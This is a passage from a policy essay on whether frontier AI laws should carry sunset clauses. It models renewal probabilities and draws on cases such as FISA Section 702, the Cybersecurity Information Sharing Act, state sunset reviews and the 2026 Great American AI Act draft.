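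The clause should also name a reviewer. An agency that reviews a law it enforces is judging its own work, while a legislative committee may not understand the technology. The Heritage Foundation's *Sunset Proposals* describes 1970s proposals that would have required agencies to justify their existence or face automatic termination. A frontier AI agency would struggle to justify itself without evidence from developers. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 partly because its disclosures give the state data on emerging risks, and a reviewer could use the same data.

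Renewal normally takes an ordinary law, so anyone who can block a law can block a renewal. In the US Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, 41 senators can keep a permanent rule in force or let a temporary one expire. Elbridge Gerry similarly argued during the First Congress's debate over import duties that without an end date, the president or a single house could prevent repeal. Drafters can't do much about the renewal vote, because one American legislature generally can't bind the next. If they required a two-thirds majority or "clear and convincing" evidence for renewal, a later legislature could drop the requirement by ordinary law.

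Finally, the drafters need to say what happens after a lapse. Usually the earlier law applies again. If a preemption clause expires, for example, states can once more enforce any AI laws they have not repealed. If a state's only frontier AI law expires, developers go back to general rules such as those on negligence and fraud. The drafters also need to provide for matters still unresolved when the law expires. The 1800 bankruptcy law let officials complete cases they had already begun. A frontier AI law could likewise preserve developers' duty to keep their records and the state's power to penalise a developer that hid an incident a month before the law expired.

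### Who gains when the legislature does nothing

According to Gersen, the only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is that the temporary law expires unless the legislature renews it. Because passing any law is difficult, this default favors the rule's opponents, who get their way if the legislature does nothing.

An end date also changes when supporters and opponents have to campaign. Supporters of a permanent law must campaign hard once to pass it, then keep defending it against repeal. A temporary law needs less defence between votes, because opponents have little reason to spend money on repealing it in its second year if it ends in its third. Its supporters must then campaign in full again to renew it. Gersen concludes that either kind of law can take more effort in total than the other. A temporary law may be easier to pass the first time, because opponents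 are conceding less.

The expiry date also makes it harder for later leaders to ignore a subject. Gersen cites a finding that expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs in 1992. A chair with no interest in AI would have to deal with a frontier AI law that was about to expire, or take some of the blame if it lapsed.

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that legislators will usually know more when they vote on renewal than when they first passed the law. He expects this to help most with newly recognised risks, where a vivid event can lead the public to demand too much regulation. An end date postpones the long-term commitment until people have had time to calm down.

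Kysar replies that people also underreact to risks. Lawmakers struggled for decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes, partly because the public was used to these products and saw regulation as the new danger. If people are already used to frontier AI, a temporary law might be too weak from the start, and its end date would make it weaker.

Gersen and Kysar also disagree about honesty. Gersen expects companies to give legislators better information if they will need legislators' trust again. But he admits that insurers gave Congress incomplete testimony about a temporary terrorism insurance law, which he calls "something of an embarrassment" for this part of his theory. Kysar thinks repeated contact can also bring legislators closer to the companies.

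Gersen favours a presumption for temporary laws when a risk is new. Kysar favours a presumption against temporary laws in general, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments, where she thinks the problems with such laws are less likely to arise. A first law on frontier AI is in many ways an experiment, so it is the kind of law on which they disagree least.

### When a temporary rule is worth trying

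The simple rule for action compared the expected benefit of a law with its expected harm. An end date limits the harm a mistaken law can do, but it also lowers the expected benefit of a useful law, which could expire while it is still needed.

Suppose a legislature is considering a safety rule for frontier models without knowing whether the danger is real. The rule brings a net gain of $3 billion a year if the danger is real and a net loss of $2 billion a year if it isn't. The legislature looks 15 years ahead, and after three years research will establish whether the danger is real.

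A permanent rule gains 45 over the 15 years if the danger is real and loses 30 if it isn't. It is worth adopting if p, the probability that the danger is real, satisfies

45p ≥ 30(1 − p)

which means a probability of at least 40%.

If the rule instead has a three-year sunset, and the legislature renews it for the other 12 years only if the danger is real, a needed rule still gains 45 but a useless one loses only 6. The threshold therefore falls to 6/51, or about 12%. A legislator who thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real should reject the permanent rule, which would lose 15 on average, and accept the temporary one, which would gain 4.2.

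Legislatures make mistakes, however, and the threshold depends on which ones they make:

| Type of rule | Gain if the danger is real | Loss if it isn't | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 45 | 30 | 40% |
| Three-year sunset, perfect renewal decisions | 45 | 6 | 12% |
| Three-year sunset, needed rules lapse half the time | 27 | 6 | 18% |
| Three-year sunset, needed rules lapse and useless rules survive half the time | 27 | 18 | 40% |

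In the last row, the legislature is as likely to renew a useless rule as a needed one, so the threshold is the same as for a permanent rule. This is true whether the shared chance of renewal is 10%, 50% or 100%. The sunset lowers the threshold only if legislators renew needed rules more often than useless ones. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* reports that legislatures rubber-stamped the renewal of most sunset laws of the 1970s, which corresponds to a chance close to 100% for both.

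A temporary rule with coin-toss renewal can also be worse than a permanent one. If the danger is 60% likely to be real, the permanent rule gains 15 on average, while the temporary one gains 9.

The comparison is a little unfair to permanent rules, because legislatures can repeal them. Kysar gives the example of an American ban on travel by HIV-positive foreigners, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and lifted in 2008 after scientific opinion had changed. Congress corrected the law without a sunset clause, but it took 15 years.

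Suppose instead that legislators always learn the truth, but deadlock defeats half of the votes that should pass. Half of the temporary rules that are needed then lapse, and half of the permanent rules that are useless stay in force. If the danger is 20% likely to be real, the temporary rule gains 0.6 on average and the permanent one loses 5.4. At 60%, the temporary rule gains 13.8 and the permanent one gains 19.8. They are equally good at 40%. With these numbers, a sunset is better for a rule that legislators consider worth trying but probably unnecessary, and a permanent rule subject to ordinary repeal is better when they expect to need it.

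### The arithmetic of repeated renewals

The discussion so far has assumed that the legislature decides once, in year three, about all the remaining years. More often, a legislature renews a law for another limited term. A law with three-year terms needs renewals in years 3, 6, 9 and 12 to last until year 15. If each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, the law has a 41% chance of lasting that long (0.8⁴). To have about an 80% chance of lasting 15 years, it would need roughly a 95% chance at each vote.

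Longer terms mean fewer renewals that could fail. If each renewal has the same 80% chance of succeeding, a five-year law, which needs two renewals to reach year 15, has a 64% chance of getting there, while a one-year law, which needs 14, has about a 4% chance.

This arithmetic assumes that each vote is independent of the others. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply if the temporary one expired, not on the temporary policy itself. Those legislators' past votes help predict how they will vote next. A law that has been renewed twice may therefore be fairly likely to be renewed a third time, unless an election has replaced the people who supported it.

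If that is right, drafters can influence renewal by choosing what follows a lapse. Legislators who dislike having many different state AI laws have a strong reason to renew a federal preemption clause, but legislators who would be content with no frontier AI law have little reason to renew a state's safety rule.

### How long the term should be

In the model, a three-year term is best because the truth becomes known after exactly three years. A ten-year term would make a useless rule cost 20 instead of 6 and raise the threshold to about 31%, even with perfect renewal. With a one-year term, legislators would have to vote on renewal twice before they learned anything new.

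Real legislators don't know when the evidence will arrive. Kysar says that in theory a law should end when it starts to do more harm than good, but that identifying this point in advance may be prohibitively expensive. She cites the legal scholar Frank Fagan's argument that terms should be shorter when circumstances change faster, with the savings weighed against the cost of more frequent reviews.

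The speed at which AI changes is a reason to give technical definitions a short term. A three-year law passed in 2023, when the 10^26 threshold first appeared, would have come up for renewal in 2026, while one with Lowi's ten-year term would last until 2033. The whole approach could also become outdated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what would happen if developers stopped getting their main gains from pretraining, the initial training of a model on very large amounts of data. Many more companies might then produce frontier models, and rules written too specifically for today's methods could lock regulators into an outdated approach. Ball expects that an entirely different system of governance may be needed once advanced AI is established.

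Rapid AI development doesn't make courts, auditors or researchers work faster, so a law with a three-year term might come up for renewal after only a few audits and before any court has ruled on a disputed duty. Legislators could deal with this by counting the term from the day the duties begin, or by giving parts of the law different terms, such as two years for a compute threshold and six for a duty to report incidents.

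### How companies respond to an end date

How much a company invests in complying with a rule depends partly on how long it expects the rule to last. Suppose a developer needs a secure facility for testing models. It can build one for $30 million and run it for $5 million a year, or pay a contractor $14 million a year. Over 15 years, its own facility would cost $105 million and the contractor would cost $210 million. Over three years, the facility would cost $45 million and the contractor $42 million. The developer will therefore build if it expects the rule to last, but hire the contractor if it expects the rule to lapse after three years.

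At the renewal vote, the developer can truthfully say that the rule costs it $14 million a year, although a permanent rule would cost half as much. The rule may also have achieved less, because a company with its own facility could test more often. Gersen describes how companies that expect a rule to end make fewer changes, which makes the rule look less useful and may lead legislators to drop it when they should keep it. Companies that do invest may pay to adapt to the rule and then pay again to change back, which Ginsburg and two colleagues call a duplicated switching cost.

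Temporary benefits have the opposite effect, because people hurry to use them. If a federal law blocked state AI rules for three years, developers might bring releases forward into that period. The number of releases would then overstate the effect of a permanent block.

Gersen expects an end date to produce better information when it comes from outside sources, such as scientific research, than when it comes from the behaviour of the affected companies. For a frontier AI law, this favours independent tests of model capabilities over surveys of compliance costs.

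### Harm that outlasts a lapse

A legislature might let a useful rule lapse by accident and pass it again a year later. If the rule required developers to watch for criminals using their AI systems, they could then resume monitoring. In the model, the loss would be one year's gain, or 3.

A lapse would matter more if the rule prevented a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because a new rule couldn't undo a release made during the lapse. If the resulting harm continued at 3 a year, a one-year lapse after year three would lose all 36 that the rule would have gained over the remaining 12 years. With a 50% chance of such a lapse, the threshold for adopting the rule is 18%. If the harm instead stops when the rule returns, the threshold is only about 12%, almost the same as with perfect renewal.

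The expiry of a preemption clause is usually easier to reverse because Congress can preempt state laws again, although companies may have spent money complying with those laws in the meantime. An unnecessary safety rule can also do lasting damage, such as driving a startup out of business, and an end date limits how long the rule can do harm. The case against expiry is strongest when a short gap in the rules could let a developer do something irreversible.

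### Alternatives to expiry

A review clause leaves the rule in force, so a needed rule always gains 45 in the model. If the review led the legislature to repeal three-quarters of useless rules after year three, the threshold would be about 21%. If nobody acted on the review, it would be 40%, as for any permanent rule. Reviewers also need current information. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) says policymakers must keep learning about the capabilities and effects of AI systems and watch for abrupt changes. A yearly report could come months after such a change. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) supports review processes linked to risk and capability thresholds, so that a new capability could trigger a review at any time.

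Legislators could still ignore the report, and one remedy is to guarantee a vote. Gersen describes a 1979 bill by Senator Edward Kennedy under which the president would have sent Congress recommendations on groups of agencies. If the committees hadn't acted within a year, the proposals would have gone directly to the floor of each house. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) discusses other laws that make later changes easier, including procedures that remove the threat of a filibuster. A guaranteed vote gives critics a chance to make their case against a rule without letting the rule expire because a committee was busy.

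Automatic updating deals with one outdated part of a law. Critics of California's vetoed SB 1047 complained that its threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs could become obsolete (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It might cover routine models and miss dangerous ones. A formula could set the threshold at, for example, one-tenth of the computation used for the largest known model. This would keep attention on the leading developers, but a model that could help build a weapon would be just as dangerous after a competitor trained a larger one.

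Ball sees a deeper problem with regulating individual models, which remains even when the threshold moves, and would instead regulate the firms that build frontier models. Legislators could also write an open-ended standard and let officials apply it to new systems. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* suggests this may be better than specifying exactly what information should trigger action. Both an open standard and an agency's power to update a threshold leave more to officials. An end date shifts power towards the legislature, which Gersen notes reduces the risk of an agency gradually changing a policy. Legislators also can't learn from an updated threshold whether the duties attached to it are worth keeping.

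A legislature could instead let a rule expire only once a replacement is in force. California, for example, could require developers to report incidents until an equivalent federal requirement applies to them. This prevents a gap in regulation, but inaction again favors the rule's supporters, who can keep the old rule by blocking every replacement. The rule then works much like a permanent law with an agreed way to end it.

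A compromise is to extend an expiring rule automatically, but only once and for a short time, such as 12 months. That protects it from an accidental lapse without making it permanent. Legislators could also let the most expensive duties expire but keep requiring incident reports and records. They would have evidence from the period without those duties if they later had to decide whether to restore them.

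## What happened when other laws were given an end date

An end date is worth having if legislators are more likely to renew a useful law than a useless one. American states have had the chance to test this since 1976, when Colorado passed the first general sunset law.

### Sunset reviews in the American states

Colorado's law put end dates on the state's regulatory agencies, many of them small boards that license a single occupation. The Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process* describes the current version of the law. A state office reviews each agency before its end date, and the legislature must then pass a bill to keep the agency. If no bill passes, the agency has a year to wind up its work.

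Sunset laws spread quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* counts 36 states with some kind of sunset law by 1982. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), a survey by Common Cause, the group that had popularised the idea, reported that a third of the adopting states had already extended their laws to more agencies.

A survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney found that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* records that Mississippi's expired at the end of 1984. Another state kept its reviews but in 1992 ended the automatic expiry of agencies every six years. Its legislature now has to pass a bill to close an agency, which puts the burden back on the agency's opponents.

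According to the figures usually quoted from the Common Cause survey, states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies by 1982 and abolished about one in five. Many of the abolished bodies were minor or inactive and had few defenders, so this rate is weak evidence against the claim that legislatures rubber-stamped most renewals. Colorado spent more than $200,000 reviewing 13 agencies in its first round and closed three small boards, which saved only a fraction of that. The state's budget is an incomplete measure, though, because a licensing board can cost consumers far more in higher prices than it costs the state to run.

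Alabama's legislature took on so many reviews at once that it couldn't examine most of the agencies seriously. States that kept the system usually spread the reviews out. According to a study by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, current review cycles run between four and twelve years. Legislative staff or state auditors examine an agency's finances and records and interview the people it affects. The legislature then renews the agency, renews it with changes, merges it with another or closes it.

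Texas has the best-known surviving system. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, created in 1977, says the legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged about 50 others. It also claims, based on its own estimates, savings many times larger than its costs. In 2017 the system nearly closed the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, although hardly anyone wanted that. The lieutenant governor held up the bill to renew the board to force a special session on other subjects, including which bathrooms transgender people could use. The legislature renewed the board in that session.

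### Did the reviews change spending or regulation?

Reformers expect only agencies and rules with real public value to survive regular scrutiny. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* calls this theory the "Good Government Hypothesis" and describes earlier research on whether this happens as mixed.

One reason is that the effect is hard to isolate. Most of the adopting states passed their laws within about six years, a period that also included a tax revolt and two recessions. If a state's spending slowed after 1980, its sunset law might have had little to do with it.

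In a 2012 paper for Mercatus, Russell Sobel and John Dove compared how the 50 states review their agencies' rules. They found that sunset provisions were the feature most consistently associated with less regulation. The association may overstate what sunsets achieve, because a state whose voters dislike regulation may be more likely both to adopt sunsets and to have fewer rules. The study also measured only how much regulation there was, not whether legislatures removed the right rules.

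Colorado's experience also suggests that reviewing rules matters more than reviewing agencies. In 1976 the state began legislative review of every new or amended rule, and in 1977 it added a five-year programme to review older rules. *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* concludes that rule review may have had a greater effect inside the state government than the agency sunsets did. A legislator may want to keep a board but drop one of its rules, which she can't do by voting on whether the board should exist.

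### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A bank that discovers an attack on its network can help others by sharing the internet address the attacker used or a sample of the malicious software. Its lawyers may advise against this, because customers could sue over the disclosure, or a court could later rule that the bank had waived its right to keep legal advice confidential. The 2015 act reduced these risks for companies that shared information with each other or the government, provided they followed its privacy rules. It limited their liability and exempted what they gave the government from public records requests. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the act also authorised companies to monitor their networks and take defensive measures.

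Congress gave the act almost ten years, until 30 September 2025. The White House and many legislators wanted to extend it for ten more. A House committee approved a ten-year extension with some changes in September, but a stopgap spending bill that would have briefly extended the act failed in the Senate, and the act lapsed as the federal government shut down. In October, two senators, one from each party, proposed a ten-year extension without changes.

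Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, was the main opponent of a long renewal. A year later he was still insisting that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He wanted to keep the government's cybersecurity agency out of decisions about what people may say online, an issue that had little to do with whether banks should warn each other about attacks.

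Congress revived the act after six weeks, in the bill that reopened the government, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It then lapsed again for four days. On 3 February the president signed a second extension, which ran to 30 September and applied retroactively from the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A third extension moved the date to 11 December 2026, a little over 14 months after the act's original ten-year term ended.

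The lapses' effect on sharing is hard to measure, because companies share voluntarily and mostly in private. Information they had shared before the first lapse stayed protected, but anything they shared during it was not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse and reconsider how they shared information. Cybersecurity Dive reported that companies that had stopped sharing might not want to restart with a new expiry date so close. In February, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) still described long-term planning as difficult.

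The retroactive renewal protected companies that had risked sharing information during the gap, but it could not help a hospital that might have blocked an attack in October 2025 if another company's lawyers had allowed a warning.

By late November 2026 the act was again weeks from expiry. Thirty-five business associations had asked Congress to keep a provision in the House's annual defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill, because a vote to begin debate had failed in July over disputes about military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost. Government funding was due to run out on the same day as the act, so the act's renewal again depended on an unrelated bill.

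### Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

Section 702 lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. A special court instead approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time. Americans' messages to those foreigners are collected too, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search the results for an American's name without a warrant. At most of the renewal deadlines, the main dispute has been whether the FBI should need a warrant for these searches.

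The section replaced a law that Congress had passed within days in August 2007, just before its summer recess, and that expired about six months later. Every renewal since 2008 has set a new end date:

| When Congress acted | What changed | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Created Section 702 | 31 December 2012 |
| December 2012 | Nothing of substance | 31 December 2017 |
| January 2018 | Required rules for searching the data and limited the FBI's searches | 31 December 2023 |
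| April 2024 | Tightened FBI searches, but widened the permitted subjects and the companies that must help | 20 April 2026 |

Short extensions filled the gaps between some of these dates. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) finds that Congress has generally changed the section through renewals. Without an end date, Section 702 might have stayed much as it was in 2008.

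The deadlines were a less reliable way to get information. In 2012 Congress renewed the section without substantive changes. Six months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, leaked documents that showed the public how the agency used it. Congress could have demanded more information before it voted, but much of what the public learned about the programme came from this illegal leak.

The next long debate was better informed. According to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a surveillance court opinion published in 2023 reported more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. That September the government's privacy oversight board reported on the programme. All five members wanted Congress to renew it with changes, and a majority wanted court review of searches for Americans,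 according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In November the majority on the House Intelligence Committee published its own reform plan, *FISA Reauthorization* (2023), which opens by warning that the section will expire if Congress fails to act.

The law that followed in 2024 required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every FBI search for an American, and required the Justice Department to audit those searches within 180 days. It banned most searches made only to find evidence of ordinary crimes. It also banned collecting messages that merely mention a target, a practice the government had stopped but could have restarted. A proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a tied vote.

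Official counts of FBI searches for Americans fell from about 119,000 in 2022 to about 5,500 in 2024. Part of the fall came before the new law, while the FBI was trying to persuade Congress to renew the section, so the approaching deadline may have helped. It is hard to say how much the deadline contributed, because the surveillance court had also been criticising the FBI for years. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the true number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches.

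### What Congress rushed, and what happened when it missed the date

The 2024 renewal passed the Senate shortly after the section's scheduled expiry at midnight. It widened the definition of companies that can be made to help with surveillance, which had covered communications providers, to include other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from places such as homes and restaurants. Goitein says the new definition reaches "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. George Croner, a former NSA lawyer, replies in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives on* that it adds no new targets and only increases the number of companies that may have to assist. The government wouldn't explain publicly which companies it had in mind, because it considered the reason classified. Most legislators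 therefore voted on an important definition they couldn't discuss in public, with the programme about to expire.

The new end date had more to do with elections than with evidence. Croner writes that conservative House members accepted the renewal only after the Speaker cut it to two years, so that the next renewal would fall under a president they expected to be Donald Trump. An inspector general's report on the reforms was due after about 18 months, which left Congress roughly six months to consider it. End dates tied to presidential terms go back to the earliest American sunset clauses. The Mercatus Center mentions the Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798, one of which expired at the end of President John Adams's term.

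In April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal of Section 702, attached to an unrelated bill that would also have banned a central bank digital currency. The Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, to run the intelligence agencies, and Democrats opposed any extension while that appointment stood (CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*). On 11 June even a three-week extension, which needed two-thirds of the House, failed 198 to 218. Nineteen Republicans voted against it (Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse*, 2026).

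Section 702 expired on 12 June. Before it did, *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), from the Senate Republican Leader's office, quoted the Joint Chiefs of Staff as warning that losing it would significantly impair American security. But collection continued, because the law lets existing court authorisations, and orders to companies under them, run until their own expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court had renewed its approval in March, so the programme could continue until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal in case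 companies began refusing to cooperate.

During the gap in 2008, Yahoo refused to comply with an order issued under the expired law, and the surveillance court ruled that the order was still valid (Brennan Center). So the 2026 lapse mainly shows that a good transition clause works, and is much weaker evidence of how the country would do without the programme.

The end date guaranteed that Congress would return to Section 702, but not that it would debate the section properly. The renewal debate then centred on who would control Congress. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the section, urged Republicans to renew it before his own party took over in January, because a Democratic Congress would pass "a very different 702" (Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026)). Others proposed adding the renewal to the defence bill. Reform groups objected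 that members would then have to accept or reject the whole bill, with no separate vote on a warrant requirement.

### The UK's blanket end date for EU law

J. W. Drury, a political scientist who had directed the Kansas legislature's research department, argued in 1982 that the US federal government was too large and complex for widespread use of sunsets. Forty years later, the British government tried to use sunsets on that scale.

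When the UK left the European Union, it kept thousands of EU-derived rules to avoid gaps in the law. They covered subjects as different as food labelling, holiday pay, chemicals and aircraft noise. In September 2022 the government introduced the Retained EU Law Bill, under which most of these rules would expire on 31 December 2023 unless ministers saved or replaced them. The bill allowed ministers to postpone the date for some rules until June 2026.

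The government didn't know how many rules there were. Its public list had about 2,400 entries in 2022, around 3,700 in January 2023 and more than 4,800 that spring, as officials and archivists kept finding more. There were roughly 320 working days between the bill's introduction and the end date, so officials would have had to deal with about 15 rules a day on top of their normal work. A single rule might need legal advice, consultation with the industry and a replacement regulation.

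A rule that nobody had found would have expired without anyone deciding that it should. Under an ordinary sunset clause, the legislature at least knows which law it is letting expire. The bill also left it mainly to ministers to choose which rules to keep, so members of Parliament who wanted to keep a rule would have had little say if a minister did nothing. The independent committee that checks the government's impact assessments rated this bill's assessment not fit for purpose.

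Much of the retained law was obsolete, and without a deadline departments had little reason to review it, so the bill's supporters had a reasonable case. But in May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, withdrew the blanket end date, saying that departments had been concentrating on which laws to preserve before the deadline instead of on meaningful reform. With so little time, the safest course for an official was to copy a rule into new law unchanged.

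The final act, passed in June 2023, instead listed 587 measures that would end that December. Everything else stayed in force unless someone changed it. Many of the listed measures no longer had any practical effect, so the change was modest compared with the original plan. The act also gave ministers a power to replace other retained laws, and put an end date of 23 June 2026 on that power rather than on the laws themselves.

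### The dispute over laws passed after a financial crisis

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School thinks Congress should routinely put end dates on major financial laws. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano observes that Congress usually passes such laws during or just after a crisis. Voters and newspapers demand action before anyone understands what went wrong, so legislators adopt proposals that advocates had already prepared. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed several accounting scandals, required independent audit committees and new checks on companies' internal controls. Romano argues that research gave little support to these measures and that they did nothing to help financial firms survive the crisis of 2007 to 2009.

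Mistakes of this kind are hard to correct. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one expensive audit requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley, and more than six decades to repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking that it had imposed in 1933. An end date would force Congress to reconsider once it knew more. Romano would also let regulators waive rules and try alternatives on a small scale, which would provide evidence to learn from. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (Romano and Levin, 2021) extends the argument to the mismatch between fixed rules and markets that keep innovating.

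She is also sceptical of relying on what companies know. The international agreement Basel II let banks calculate how much capital they needed from their own risk estimates, which failed badly in the financial crisis. A frontier AI law that depends on developers' assessments of their own models could fail in a similar way.

John Coffee of Columbia Law School accepts that crises produce financial reform, but he thinks the greater danger comes afterwards. He describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A crisis lets a determined politician pass a strong law. Then the public loses interest, regulators apply the law half-heartedly, enforcement is weak and the legislature eventually trims it. Coffee calls protection against a collapse of the financial system a "political orphan", because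 even the groups that normally speak for investors may side with banks if the rules reduce lending and jobs. His later paper, *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), traces the pattern back to 1720 and describes how the industry wears reforms down by "a thousand cuts".

On this view, a sunset would schedule the second vote for the worst possible time. The industry would no longer need to weaken the law piece by piece, since it could end the law by blocking one bill. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the financial crisis, would have been especially vulnerable. It required 400 sets of rules, and by Romano's own account regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. A five-year sunset would have ended the act while agencies were still writing many of those rules.

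The history of Dodd-Frank, which had no sunset clause, gives both Coffee and Romano some support. In 2018 Congress eroded the law, as Coffee predicted, by raising the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with about $209 billion, and the Federal Reserve's own review listed weaker rules and supervision after the 2018 law among the causes, along with bad management. But the change also shows that Congress can revise a permanent financial law within eight years, which weakens Romano's claim that such laws are stuck. She could reply that Congress acted at the industry's request and not in response to evidence.

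Some crisis laws have survived an end date. Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934 as a temporary scheme, which Congress extended and then made permanent in 1935. By then bank failures had fallen sharply, and millions of depositors could see what they would lose if the insurance ended. In 2002 Congress passed a three-year government backstop for terrorism insurance, and has since extended it several times with support from insurers and property companies. A safety rule that costs an industry money and prevents a disaster nobody has seen lacks both the visible benefits of deposit insurance and the industry support behind the terrorism backstop.

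In the earlier model of a three-year sunset, a permanent rule was worth adopting if the danger had at least a 40% chance of being real. If legislators learn, as Romano expects, and mostly renew needed rules and drop useless ones, the threshold falls well below 40%. Coffee's theory implies that they may do the reverse, because the rules that prevent the most harm can also cost the industry the most. If they renewed needed rules a quarter of the time and useless ones half the time, a needed rule would gain 18 on average over the 15 years and a useless one would lose 18. The threshold would then be 50%, so a rule with a sunset would be harder to justify than a permanent one.

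### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

Both federal laws that lapsed had powerful supporters. Business groups and the White House backed the cybersecurity act, and the president, the military and leading members of both parties backed Section 702. A frontier safety law would probably have weaker support at renewal, since the people it protects are scattered and the companies it regulates would include some of the richest in the world. But both lapses owed a lot to the Senate's 60-vote threshold and Congress's habit of packing many subjects into one urgent bill. Renewal could be fairly routine in a state where one party controls the legislature and the governor's office.

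None of these cases involved a subject that changes as fast as AI. A board that licenses barbers does much the same work at the end of a six-year cycle as at the beginning. Rapid change is a reason to review a law often, but frequent review doesn't guarantee that anyone will update the technical parts. Congress left Section 702's definition of a communications provider unchanged when it renewed the law in 2012 and 2018. By the time Congress changed the definition in 2024, it rested on internet architecture that was almost 40 years old. The cybersecurity act has aged better, probably because it protects the sharing of warnings, which remains useful when the attacks change. Duties to report incidents may likewise need less revision than a compute threshold.

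A review of a frontier AI law would be easier than the reviews in Alabama or the UK because there are few frontier developers. A legislative office could examine every large company and read all its incident reports, but it would have more trouble drawing conclusions. Researchers could calculate what share of 1,500 state agencies had closed, but if five companies reported two serious incidents before a law and one after it, the difference could easily be chance. A single end date for every state AI law would bring back the British problem, because states already have well over a hundred such laws.

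Lapses also did less damage in these cases than they might with frontier AI. Colorado gives a closing agency a year to wind up, surveillance under Section 702 could continue under existing court approvals, and Congress could renew the cybersecurity act retroactively because the act protected companies from lawsuits. A state would find it much harder to penalise a developer for skipping a safety test that no law required at the time.

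## Expiry dates in AI bills and laws

American legislators have started putting end dates in AI bills. These dates can apply to duties on developers, limits on what states may do, exemptions from rules, or government programmes. A company that wants fewer rules benefits when a duty expires, but loses when an exemption or a limit on the states expires.

The most detailed example is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It set end dates for developers' duties, for a limit on the states and for a federal AI office. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and its rules for frontier developers, heavily revised, became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

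### What would end after three years

Section 111 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It would also require developers with more than $50 million to publish a report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

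Section 112 would require the large developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization to audit them every six months. Unlike Illinois's auditors, these organizations would also judge whether each developer's framework was good enough.

Section 121 would forbid states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law specifically regulating the development of an AI model. States could still apply general laws and laws about what happens once a model is deployed.

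All three sections would expire three years after enactment unless Congress reauthorised them before then. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions the end date only for section 121, and Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, likewise describes a three-year limit on preemption alone. A reader could conclude that the transparency and audit duties were permanent and only preemption was temporary. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) correctly reported that the duties would expire too.

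The draft contains two more end dates that Congress could easily overlook at renewal. Section 102 would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, a statutory basis for three years. The centre's director would license the auditors and receive the incident reports, so the duties in sections 111 and 112 would be hard to administer without it. After three years, a separate clause in section 111 would end the department's power to write regulations. If Congress extended section 111 but forgot that clause, the duties would continue under rules that the department could no longer update.

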